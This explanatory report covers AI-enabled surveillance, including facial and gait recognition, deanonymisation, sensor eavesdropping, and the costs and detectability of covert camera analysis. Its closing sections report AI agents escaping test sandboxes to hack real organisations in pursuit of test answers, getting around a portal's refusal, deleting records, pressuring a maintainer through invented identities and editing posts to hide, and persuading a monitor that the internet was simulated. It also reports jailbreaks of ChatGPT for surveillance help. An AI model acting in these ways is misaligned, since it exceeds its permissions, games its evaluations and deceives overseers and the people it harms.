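Street tests of facial recognition are too small to show precisely how much false alerts differ by race. The National Physical Laboratory, using a watch list of 180,000 and a lower match threshold than the police use, found false alerts on 5 percent of Black women's passes by the camera and none of white women's. At the police threshold, there were too few false alerts to compare groups. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge trial were Black, compared with about a quarter of all participants. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial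 recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people London's system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. Ten is a small sample, and the share also depends on where the police use the cameras and who is on the watch list.

The Cambridge trial also found that the software was more likely to recognise Black people who were on the list. This can happen alongside a higher rate of false alarms. If a network generally gives higher scores to pairs of Black faces, more true matches and more false ones will be above the threshold.

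The imbalance is worse in some older software. The British police search about 19 million custody photographs with a program that returns a list of possible matches. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says the list includes the right person in over 99 percent of searches when their photograph is in the database. But Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives false positive rates of 5.5 percent for Black people, 4 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer suspects. The Home Office has since bought a new program that it says can run without significant differences between groups.

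Human review does not reliably catch mistaken face matches. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people, had been linked to such mistakes. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly covered face. His arrest gave him a chance to contest the match, but a person misidentified by a secret system would never learn that their file contained someone else's movements.

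### Following people by clothes and gait

When a camera cannot get a good view of a face, software can try to recognise the whole person. Re-identification across cameras works much like face recognition, except that the list of numbers describes clothing, build and anything the person is carrying.

Programs are good at recognising the same person on different cameras over short periods. On Market-1501, a standard test set that Liang Zheng and colleagues published in 2015, the best programs rank a correct picture first in more than 95 percent of searches. The set covers 1,501 people filmed by six cameras outside a university supermarket. Programs do much worse when people change clothes. In *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* (2022), Xinqian Gu and colleagues tested their program on 71 people. It found all of them when they wore the same outfit, but only 55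 percent after they had changed. A stalker or an agency could use this method to follow someone across a shopping centre, but would need a face, a phone or a number plate to find that person in different clothes the next morning.

A person's gait, or way of walking, changes less often than their clothes and is visible from further away. Gait recognition software usually reduces the walker to a moving outline and compares outlines by rhythm and shape. *OpenGait* (Chao Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested a program on indoor recordings of people filmed from 11 angles. The program identified 98 percent of them when they walked normally and 77 percent when they wore a coat. On pictures of 4,000 people from 39 cameras in a supermarket, where shoppers turned, stopped and walked behind shelves, it identified 65 percent. The Chinese company Watrix has sold gait recognition to police since about 2018,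 but the claims about its accuracy come from the company itself.

### Asking questions of a long video

Vision-language models can describe what people on camera are doing, and users can search the descriptions later. *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025) explains that older video software could detect only the things its makers had trained it on. A newer model can find a zebra without having seen a picture of one, if it has learned that a zebra is like a horse with stripes. A user can also tell it in ordinary language to report anyone who "is behaving suspiciously", and leave the interpretation to the model.

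Long videos are difficult for AI models to process. An hour of video at 25 frames a second contains 90,000 frames, so most models process only a sample of them. In 2025, Google's Gemini sampled one frame a second by default. At that rate, a model can easily follow a conversation on a bench but may miss a hand going into a bag. Other methods discard detail within the frames. *FLoC* (2025), for example, compresses a long video by keeping a small, representative selection of the visual information.

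Models do well on general tests of video understanding. In May 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 84.8 percent of questions correctly on Video-MME, a test based on 900 videos that last from seconds to an hour. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so random guessing would average 25 percent. Most of the videos come from YouTube and were filmed by people who chose a subject and pointed the camera at it.

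*SurveillanceVQA-589K* (2025) tests models on tasks closer to a security guard's work. It contains 589,380 questions and answers about surveillance clips of ordinary scenes, crimes and accidents. The eight models in the study did noticeably worse when they had to explain why something had happened or interpret an abnormal event. The scores are less certain because AI helped write the questions, and the best models of late 2026 are several generations newer than those in the study.

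Neither test measures the mistakes a model would make when monitoring an empty car park for a month. If it falsely reported one suspicious event in every thousand hours, a network of 10,000 cameras would produce 240 false reports a day. Stanley cites IPVM, which analyses the surveillance industry and tested one company's product, finding some results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". A secret watcher could still find such a tool useful for searching footage, because they could quickly check 20 suggested clips and discard the wrong ones. Relying on the model to detect everything important would be much riskier.

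### Working out where a picture was taken

AI models can work out where a photograph was taken from clues such as road markings, plants, building styles and the language on signs, even if the file's location data has been removed. In *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Weidi Luo and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model 50 photographs of people in real surroundings. The model placed 60 percent of the photographs within a mile of where they were taken. Street layout and front garden design were among the most useful clues, and covering such clues made the model less accurate.

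The investigative group Bellingcat ran a harder test in *Have LLMs Finally Mastered Geolocation?* (2025). It asked 20 models to locate 25 of its own unpublished holiday photographs, which the models could not have seen online. Only three models, all from OpenAI, did better than Google Lens, an ordinary image search tool, and not by much. They also sometimes gave wrong answers confidently.

These tests used real photographs, so the ability works outside the laboratory, though less well for a plain room or an empty field. A hacked camera's internet address often reveals its town, and the view from the lens could narrow the location to a street. That would help an intruder with access to thousands of cameras find the few near a particular building.

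### From a description to a name

Without a watch list, a watcher can still try to identify a face by searching the public internet. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected camera glasses to PimEyes, a commercial search engine for faces. A language model picked out the person's name from the web pages that PimEyes found, and other sites supplied details such as a home address. The system often worked on strangers in public, but it could not name people who had no pictures online. The students did not release their code, but every part of the system was already available to the public.

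Language models can also identify people from what they write. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues collected the accounts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each account and let it search the web. The agent took minutes to do what could take a human investigator hours. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest.

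The 67 percent success rate is probably too high for accounts meant to be anonymous, because people who link an account to their real name are not trying hard to hide. The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine and given two wrong answers. The researchers judged these matches themselves because nobody had confirmed the scientists' names.

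They then built a system that could search many more accounts. One language model extracts personal details from each account, a mathematical comparison shortlists the most similar profiles, and another model reasons about which, if any, belongs to the same person. With the system set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, it matched 45.1 percent of the Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. An older method without language models matched 0.1 percent. Without the reasoning step, the new system matched only 4.4 percent, so most of its matches depended on that step. At the same accuracy, it matched only 2.8 percent of Reddit users across different film forums, probably because people reveal less about themselves when discussing films.

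The same approach might work on notes made from video. A camera outside a block of flats could show that a resident cycles to work, has a greyhound and wears a hospital uniform, and the resident may well have mentioned these details online. But Lermen and colleagues tested only text, and a description made from video would contain its own errors.

Location trails are easier to connect to a name. In 2019 Stuart Thompson and Charlie Warzel of The New York Times obtained a file with the movements of more than 12 million American phones. They identified military officials, lawyers and a Secret Service agent by comparing places in the file with public information such as home addresses. They did this by hand, one person at a time, but an AI agent that can search the web could do the same for a long list of phones.

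### Speech and typing from motion sensors

A phone's motion sensors react to very small movements, including the vibration of its own loudspeaker. This signal is strong because the sensors and the loudspeaker sit in the same case. In *Learning-based Practical Smartphone Eavesdropping with Built-in Accelerometer* (2020), Zhongjie Ba and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise speech from these vibrations, and it recognised 78 percent of spoken digits.

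Access to a phone's motion sensors would let a malicious app pick up the other side of a call on speakerphone, or a voice message played aloud, without permission to use the microphone. It would not pick up the phone's owner talking, because a voice in the air barely shakes the phone. Speech from the quieter speaker that people hold to the ear is harder to recover. In *EarSpy* (2022), Ahmed Tanvir Mahdad and colleagues recognised just over half of the digits played through it. Free conversation would be much harder to recognise than digits, which have only ten possible answers.

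Ba's experiment used up to 500 readings a second. Since Android 12, released in 2021, apps have needed permission to take more than 200 a second. But Android grants this permission automatically when the app is installed, so the user can't refuse it.

Typing also moves the phone, in a slightly different direction for each key. In an early experiment, *TouchLogger* (2011), Liang Cai and Hao Chen correctly inferred from these movements more than 70 percent of the keys pressed on a number pad. At that rate, a guess at a four-digit code would be right about a quarter of the time. The phone was an old model, and walking or riding a bus would add movements that hide the keystrokes.

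The published investigations of phone spyware do not describe programs that listen through motion sensors. Spyware that controls a phone can use the microphone, which picks up speech better, so listening through motion sensors would make more sense for an ordinary app without microphone access.

### Recognising people from Wi-Fi

Wi-Fi can reveal who is in a room even if they carry no device, because a human body absorbs and reflects radio waves. Phones and laptops regularly send the router reports on how its signal is reaching them, so that it can aim the signal better. These reports are unencrypted, and anyone within range can record them. In *BFId* (2025), Julian Todt, Felix Morsbach and Thorsten Strufe of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used such reports to identify 197 volunteers as they walked through a test area, and the software was right almost every time.

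The Wi-Fi system had learned from labelled recordings of the same volunteers in the same place, so it could tell known people apart but could not name a stranger. Moving the furniture or the router, or having several people walk around at once, would change the signals. *WhoFi* (2025), another Wi-Fi system, scored 95.5 percent on a set of recordings of only 14 people.

A café owner could in theory use the method to recognise regular customers, and a state could use it where cameras would attract attention. Both would first have to record each person at that location and learn who they were, most easily with a camera.

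## Calculations of cost, data volume and the chance of staying unnoticed

At current prices, a cheap AI model could describe a picture from each U.S. surveillance camera every ten seconds for $30 billion to $40 billion a year. A large government could afford that, and watching a thousand chosen people the same way would cost only a few million dollars. Obtaining the video secretly is harder than paying for the analysis, because the cameras together produce about nine times as much data as American homes upload. Short text descriptions would be small enough to hide, but few cameras can generate them yet.

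### The price of watching every American camera

AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of the data a model reads or writes. A token of text is about four characters long. A picture takes from a few dozen to a few thousand tokens, depending on how much detail the model needs.

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimated the cost of using AI to analyse pictures from 100 million cameras. He assumed one picture every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per picture and a price of ten cents per million tokens. Each camera would then supply 8,640 pictures, or 8.64 million tokens, a day. Analysing them would cost 86 cents a day, or about $315 a year. The total for all the cameras would be $31.5 billion a year, roughly three times the FBI's annual budget.

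The figure of 100 million cameras is about right, and the true total could be a third higher or lower without changing the argument. Informa Markets' *Trends in Video Surveillance* reports an estimate by the research firm Omdia of one camera for every four Americans, or about 85 million. That estimate probably leaves out most video doorbells, which about 33 million American homes have, according to the market research firm Parks Associates.

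The figure of 1,000 tokens is also reasonable, but someone trying to save money could use far fewer. Google's *Media resolution*, a guide for programmers, gives 1,120 tokens as the default for a single image and 70 for a frame of video, which Google considers enough to describe most actions. At 70 tokens, analysing the pictures would cost $2.2 billion a year instead of $31.5 billion. The images would give the model less detail, so it might identify a man getting into a van but miss the number plate.

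Some AI models are available for about ten cents per million tokens. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, has listed Qwen3 VL 8B, a small Chinese vision-language model that anyone can download, at eight cents. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at ten cents, or half that for customers who can wait for the results. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs 30 cents, and Google's much more capable Gemini 4 Neon costs $3.

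Patel left out the cost of the model's answers. A 200-character note is about 50 tokens, and output from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite costs 40 cents per million tokens. One note per picture would add $63 per camera, or $6.3 billion in all. With 70-token pictures, the notes would cost nearly three times as much as the pictures. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 1,000-token pictures, the total for pictures and notes would be about $134 billion.

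The ten-second interval is arbitrary. A person walks about 14 metres in that time and could pass a doorway camera between two pictures. Taking one picture a second would raise Patel's figure to $315 billion. But many cameras face empty corridors or parked cars for most of the night, so software that skips unchanged pictures would save much of the cost.

A different calculation gives a similar result. Fora Soft, a video software company, puts the cost of renting a graphics processor to run a simple detection program at about $24 per camera a month, or $288 a year. Such a program finds people and vehicles but does not describe what they are doing. Each processor handles about 24 cameras, so covering the whole country would require more than four million processors.

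Capacity is a problem for Patel's version too. It would require about 26 quadrillion tokens a month, twenty times the 1.3 quadrillion that Google reported in October 2025 for all its products. Nobody could buy that much at the list price, so a government would have to build much of the computing capacity first.

### Whether the price really falls tenfold every year

Patel also assumes that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year, which would cut the cost to about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. This assumption affects the forecast more than any other input.

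The best evidence suggests that the price of running AI models is falling fast, but not necessarily for this kind of work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared what it cost to run models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. For a given score, the price fell by a factor of five to ten a year. On the science test, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also gives a very rough range of five to ten, and warns that the decline may slow because models can shrink only so far before they lose general ability. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but it compared prices per token, so it did not account for newer models often using more tokens.

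Describing a street scene is fairly easy, and small, cheap models can already do it. The slower rates of price decline may therefore be more relevant than the faster ones, although none of these tests used camera footage. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the token prices of economy models halve about every 1.1 years. Google's cheapest current models have become more expensive with each generation. They are also more capable, but a customer who needs only the earlier abilities still pays roughly the same price as before.

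| Yearly fall in price | Basis | Patel's bill after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Patel's assumption | $315 million | $3 million |
| 5-fold | Low end of the range in Gundlach and colleagues | $1.3 billion | $50 million |
| 1.9-fold | Du, economy models | $8.9 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 1.7-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, lowest scores | $10.9 billion | $3.8 billion |

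After four years, the highest cost in the table is more than a thousand times the lowest. A rich country could afford even the highest, though, so the cost of analysis is unlikely to protect its population for long. Patel concludes that political expectations would then be the main obstacle. But the calculation starts with pictures the government already has, and a secret watcher would first have to get them.

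### Copying video, stills or notes

A camera with a fairly sharp picture produces about 2 megabits of compressed video a second, or 21.6 GB a day. A hundred million such cameras would produce about 2.2 exabytes (2.2 billion GB) a day.

American homes upload far less than this. OpenVault's *Download:Upload ratio falls 32.5% since 2019* (2026) reports average uploads of 58.2 GB per subscriber a month. POTs and PANs' *Broadband Usage in 4Q 2025* (2026) assumes roughly 120 million subscribers, which would bring total uploads to about 0.23 exabytes a day. Internet providers would almost certainly notice a ninefold increase.

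A watcher could reduce the data volume by copying only one still picture every ten seconds, or by having software on or near the camera write a short note about each picture and sending only the notes. The last column of the table uses Fora Soft's typical cloud storage price of 2.3 cents per GB a month.

| What leaves the camera | Per camera per day | 100 million cameras per day | Yearly cost of storing the last 30 days |
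|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous video | 21.6 GB | 2.2 exabytes | $18 billion |
| A 50 kB still every ten seconds | 432 MB | 43 petabytes | $360 million |
| A 200-byte note every ten seconds | 1.7 MB | 173 terabytes | $1.4 million |

A day's notes from the whole country would fit on fewer than ten large hard drives.

In a single home, one camera sending continuous video would upload 648 GB a month, 11 times what the average home uploads, and would nearly double the home's total data use. A family whose provider charges extra above a monthly limit might notice the extra data use on the bill. The stills would add 13 GB a month, increasing normal uploads by about a fifth, and the notes would increase them by less than a thousandth.

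Some cameras normally send a lot of data. Google's *Learn about internet bandwidth & speed requirements for Nest cameras* explains that the cameras upload video to the company's service. Verkada, by contrast, designed its cameras to send only small pictures and descriptive data when nobody is viewing them, at 20 to 50 kilobits a second. Sending a still every ten seconds would take 40 kilobits a second, so stolen stills could roughly double the camera's idle traffic. Anyone checking the total would see the change, but it would be very small compared with the traffic when the owner watches live.

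### Whether cameras could write the notes themselves

Many cameras now have an AI chip, but it is usually designed for simpler jobs than describing a scene. Omdia estimated around 2023 that 30 percent of network cameras had an advanced AI processor, and predicted that close to 70 percent would by 2026. ABI Research's *Global Installed Base of Smart City Cameras with an AI Chipset* (2021) forecast that more than 65 percent of cameras shipped in 2025 would have an AI chip. Both definitions can include cameras whose chips can only tell a person from a cat.

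Ambarella, which makes camera chips, has advertised a newer one that can search the camera's own footage for anything the user describes in ordinary words. Its example uses a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. Such a model could find a red van, and the camera would need to send only the matching pictures.

Writing a description takes a larger model. *Seeing at the Edge* (Liao, Kondle and colleagues, 2026) describes a small vision-language model running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, with an added AI chip that had 8 GB of memory. The model wrote about 17 tokens a second, so a 50-token note would take about three seconds, plus the time to process the picture. At that speed, the device could probably keep up with one camera. When the model ran on the Pi's ordinary processor instead, the Pi overheated during long sessions and slowed down.

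Cheap cameras typically have well under 1 GB of memory and no fan, so most of those already installed could not run such a model. An intruder would also have to prepare a separate version for each type of chip. They could more easily run the model on a recorder or computer at the same site, or use the person detector that many cameras already have. If people appear in one still out of 20, sending only those stills would cut the data sent from 432 MB to about 22 MB a day.

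### How long intruders go unnoticed

No good measurements exist of how long a hijacked camera usually goes unnoticed. The closest evidence comes from investigations of company networks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* reports that intruders discovered in 2024 had been inside for a median of 11 days. The median was five days when the intruders announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom, and 26 days when an outsider such as the police raised the alarm. A spy who wants to keep watching has no reason to announce the intrusion, and the statistics leave out intrusions that nobody found.

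Intruders go unnoticed much longer on devices that can't run security software. In September 2025 Google's researchers described a suspected Chinese spying campaign that used a program called BRICKSTORM, often on network equipment that can't run such software. The intruders had gone unnoticed for an average of 393 days. Cameras generally can't run security software either, which makes the reported years of undetected access in Tehran easier to believe.

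Monitoring a device's traffic from outside can work very well against attacks that generate a lot of traffic. For *N-BaIoT* (2018), Yair Meidan, Michael Bohadana and colleagues infected nine household devices, including security cameras and a baby monitor, with Mirai and a similar program. Their software, trained on each device's normal traffic, detected every attack, on average within a fraction of a second. But the infected devices were searching for other devices to infect and flooding other computers with data, whereas a camera that sends out 1.7 MB of text a day behaves almost normally.

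Security products sold to households offer less protection. In *Protected or Porous* (2023), Anna Maria Mandalari and colleagues ran thousands of automated tests on popular products for guarding home devices and concluded that they may not prevent common security and privacy risks. Even traffic to an unfamiliar destination is weak evidence of a break-in, because Jingjing Ren, Daniel Dubois and colleagues found in 2019 that 72 of 81 household devices contacted at least one company other than their maker.

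An office that allows its cameras to connect only to the recorder has a much better chance of noticing secret data collection, because any other connection, however small, is suspicious. Few homes have such a rule, and the owner of a cloud camera can't adopt one this strict because the camera has to connect to its maker's servers.

### Heat, battery and data use on a phone

A phone has enough memory to run a small vision-language model, but a phone that analysed its surroundings all day would feel warm and need charging early. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a recent OnePlus phone and two small computers. The models responded too slowly for practical use, and running them continuously heated the devices enough to force them to slow down.

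Sending the data elsewhere for analysis avoids most of the heat but uses more of the owner's data allowance. An hour of video at 2 megabits a second takes up 0.9 GB. An hour of compressed speech takes up only about 7 MB, and a transcript about 50 kB, so audio collection is much easier to hide than video collection.

Spyware makers have planned for these signs for years. According to an early product description of Pegasus, leaked in 2015, the software stopped sending data when the battery fell below 5 percent and used only Wi-Fi when the phone was abroad, where mobile data was expensive. In 2023 Kaspersky found spyware on its employees' iPhones, in a case it called Operation Triangulation. The spyware's microphone module checked the battery level before recording.

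Kaspersky discovered that spyware because it was monitoring traffic on its office Wi-Fi, and the oldest traces dated from 2019. Some of its employees, who work in computer security, had apparently carried infected phones for years. Heat and short battery life are poor warnings for everyone else, because an old battery causes both much more often than spyware does.

### A thousand people or everyone

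Suppose a government wants to follow 1,000 people, and ten cameras cover each person's home, workplace and usual routes. By Patel's method, analysing the pictures from all 10,000 cameras would cost about $3.2 million a year, or $3,150 per person. Paying someone $20 an hour to watch the ten cameras covering one person day and night would cost about $175,000 a year. The government could also use a cheap model to pick out the important pictures and pay for Gemini 4 Neon to examine only those.

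The data would be manageable as well. The 10,000 cameras would produce 216 terabytes of video a day, which is a large but ordinary amount for a data centre. Notes on that video would take up 17 GB. Access would probably cost more than analysis. At the price NSO charged European governments, monitoring 1,000 phones at once would cost about $470 million a year if the licence covered one year. That is nearly 150 times the cost of analysing the cameras' video with AI.

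Secrecy also gets harder as the number of cameras grows. If people discovered one in every 10,000 hacked cameras each year (an invented rate, for illustration), an operation with 1,000 cameras would have about a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed for a year. With 10,000 cameras the chance would be about 37 percent, and with 100 million there would be about 10,000 discoveries a year. As with phone spyware, one discovery could lead to a fix that ends the whole operation.

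A government that spies only on chosen targets can avoid well-guarded cameras and stop using a camera once it is no longer useful. To watch everyone, it would have to include the cameras of banks, embassies and security researchers, who are the most likely to notice.

### Many owners, few cloud services

The main objection to the feasibility of secret mass surveillance is that nobody can switch on all the cameras from one place. They belong to millions of homes, shops and public bodies and use different firmware and passwords. TechInsights' *EZVIZ and Ring Remain Smart Home Surveillance Camera Leaders* calls the market for home cameras "highly fragmented". An intruder who broke into each brand separately would need many exploits and would risk discovery with each one.

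Cloud services weaken this objection, as the Verkada breach showed. TechInsights also reports that the two largest brands, China's EZVIZ and Amazon's Ring, accounted for nearly a quarter of home camera sales worldwide in 2023. EZVIZ sold more than twice as many as Ring, so Ring's share was at most about 8 percent. Ring's share is larger in the United States, where Parks Associates ranks it first for video doorbells. Access to a few companies' systems could therefore expose tens of millions of American homes, though not every camera in the country.

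It would also leave much less evidence, because analysing video that the maker already holds adds no network traffic in the customer's home. Only the company's employees and access records could reveal the analysis.

This works only for video the company receives and can decode. A Verkada camera normally sends at most 50 kilobits a second. If the company's servers requested continuous video, the camera would have to send at least 40 times as much, and a customer with 50 cameras would probably notice the slow connection.

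## Whether an AI would do this without being told to

Even with access to devices and cheap analysis, secret collection happens only if someone wants the data. In the known cases involving cameras and phones, a person or an institution wanted it. In 2026, however, AI agents broke into several real organisations' computer systems while trying to finish tasks people had given them. Nobody had told them to attack those organisations, and some of the agents copied private data. None of these incidents involved a camera or a phone, and no published incident shows an AI spying on people for its own purposes.

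An AI can also simply help a person who asks, and the evidence for that is more direct.

### Help for people who ask

In the spring of 2026, Hussain and Vincent sent ChatGPT 110 requests for help with surveillance and related kinds of control (*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, 2026). They used the free public website without logging in. The requests fell into seven categories, including planning camera networks, profiling a particular person, writing surveillance software and inferring private facts such as someone's health. Half of the requests stated the task plainly, and the rest were jailbreaks, which are worded to get around a model's refusals, for example by presenting the task as fiction or as an official exercise.

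ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks. The two sets asked for different things, so the gap between them does not measure how much the jailbreak wording helped. When the researchers retried the 22 failed plain requests with a standard jailbreak opening, eight succeeded, which is a better clue to the wording's effect.

ChatGPT helped especially often with requests about cameras and sensors. It helped with 12 of the 15 requests to plan surveillance infrastructure, but only 8 of the 18 about disinformation and censorship. When asked for a system that could match faces on 500 camera streams at once, it listed the hardware and software. An airport might have a good reason to ask for that. But ChatGPT also described a hidden network of microphones for an apartment building, which hardly anyone has a good reason to request.

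ChatGPT sometimes gave the information even when it refused. In one answer, it declined to help suppress dissidents, then described how a government could combine street cameras, phone records and social media to identify a protest's organisers.

The proportions apply only to these 110 requests, which Hussain and Vincent developed by trial and error on ChatGPT and do not present as a representative sample. They tested one product, whose website did not show the exact model version. One person judged all the answers, and two AI models that judged the same answers agreed with that person 85 to 95 percent of the time. The plain requests asked for a single paragraph or a piece of code. A paragraph about where to put cameras leaves most of the work of building a network undone, and it gives nobody access to an existing one. The researchers did not check how much of the advice an ordinary web search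 would have found. They think that a skilled engineer would probably manage without ChatGPT, and that people or states with little technical skill would gain more.

People have sought such help for real projects. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The tool was meant to find human rights demonstrations and report them to the Chinese authorities. The same people used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and translate protest announcements. According to OpenAI, the tool itself appeared to run on a version of Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download. If so, the developers would still have had the tool after losing access to ChatGPT.

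### Hacking exercises that reached real organisations

Most evidence about agents taking data without being asked comes from security tests that went wrong. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The developers had therefore told these agents to hack something, but not the real organisations they broke into.

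The largest case began as a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its agents escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* puts the number of agents at roughly 700. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained what OpenAI calls limited private data, and took login details for several systems, including the company's internal messaging.

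OpenAI attributes this to the agents cheating and rarely giving up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board, 93 percent were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer but kept going because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI let outsiders examine the case, and METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, likewise describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days.

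Anthropic has disclosed four cases. In each, it had told the model that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left the connection open. The first three, which Anthropic published in July, went as follows:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data, and it downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records.
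- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. It used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, went looking for it and broke into unrelated systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

SecurityWeek reported that the fourth case occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a short summary of that report, adds that the model read personal information.

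Anthropic changed its explanation between July and September. It first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its makers want. The models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When its researchers showed the evidence piece by piece to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 percent of its steps. This difference fits the later explanation much better than it fits an honest mistake.

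The research model's decision to stop is also less reassuring than it first looked. Anthropic replayed the run many times from the moment the model recognised the company, and the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of replays.

Meta and Google had similar incidents during tests run with Irregular, the firm that also built Anthropic's exercises. According to Tom's Guide, Meta's model exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems, while a Gemini model got into systems at three companies. Both developers blamed a configuration error that had left the models connected to the internet.

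An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to collecting information on people. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access for a hacking challenge. Its *Incident Report* found that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and, according to The Record, read their public profiles. It then used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

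Nobody had told the agent to deceive or investigate anyone. Some instructions had mistakenly led agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish literally but in a way the wisher never wanted.

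### The Medicare case

An incident in Australia is more relevant to everyday use because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending requested data from the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and the portal denied the request. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the agent got around the refusal and accessed files without authorisation. The agent also wrote files to an internal server, according to *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* (Asianet Newsable).

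OpenAI says its models were looking for answers during an internal evaluation and "took actions we did not intend". It says the agent saw only overall health statistics and the names of internal files. The Australian government agrees that the portal held no individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese warned that the agent might have affected three other government sites, but officials quoted in BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* said it had used only public information there, with authorisation.

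The portal contained nothing private, so no patient lost any privacy. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent was avoiding personal data. If the answer had been in an equally poorly protected database of patient records, an agent this persistent might well have opened it.

Other OpenAI agents misbehaved on similar research tasks, though less seriously. Fortune (2026) reports that agents working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa exchanged more than 100 messages through public text-sharing sites. Agents looking up FBI crime data also exposed one person's access key in a public log. Reuters (2026) described the use of outside websites as closer to spam than to hacking. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations its models might have affected.

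### How far the incidents apply to cameras and phones

The published accounts do not mention an agent accessing a camera, microphone or phone. Mythos 5 did search for a phone number, but only because it needed one to register an account. The closest case involving cameras is still the DJI Romo, where a man directed the AI.

The incidents do suggest when an agent might use a camera. These agents took data when they thought it would help them finish a task, and the information needed for most tasks is in documents, databases or code. A camera would be useful for questions about the physical world, such as whether a shop is busy or a tenant has moved out. If a landlord asked about a tenant, an agent could look for a camera facing the building. It might not have to break in, since some cameras are open to anyone. The tenant would not know, and the landlord might not know either. Nobody has reported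 such a case, but it would require less skill than the agents showed at Hugging Face.

It is hard to say how often agents go this far. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of tests and training and found only the four incidents, which involved seven runs. Most of the runs searched presumably gave the model no chance to reach the internet, so the rate is weak evidence about agents that do have access. AISI's rate of 10 in 122 is probably too high for ordinary use, because the institute set a very hard hacking task and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

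Those filters and other safeguards make a large difference. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. Both companies ran these tests themselves, after the event. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's arguments led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated.

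Most of these agents did little to hide, yet the organisations failed to notice them. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal its actions, but the two victims it reached first had not detected the intrusions. Australia learned in September about an intrusion in June. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the company did not understand what was happening until July. An agent's data collection can therefore stay secret even if the agent does not try to hide it.

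### The argument that any AI would want information

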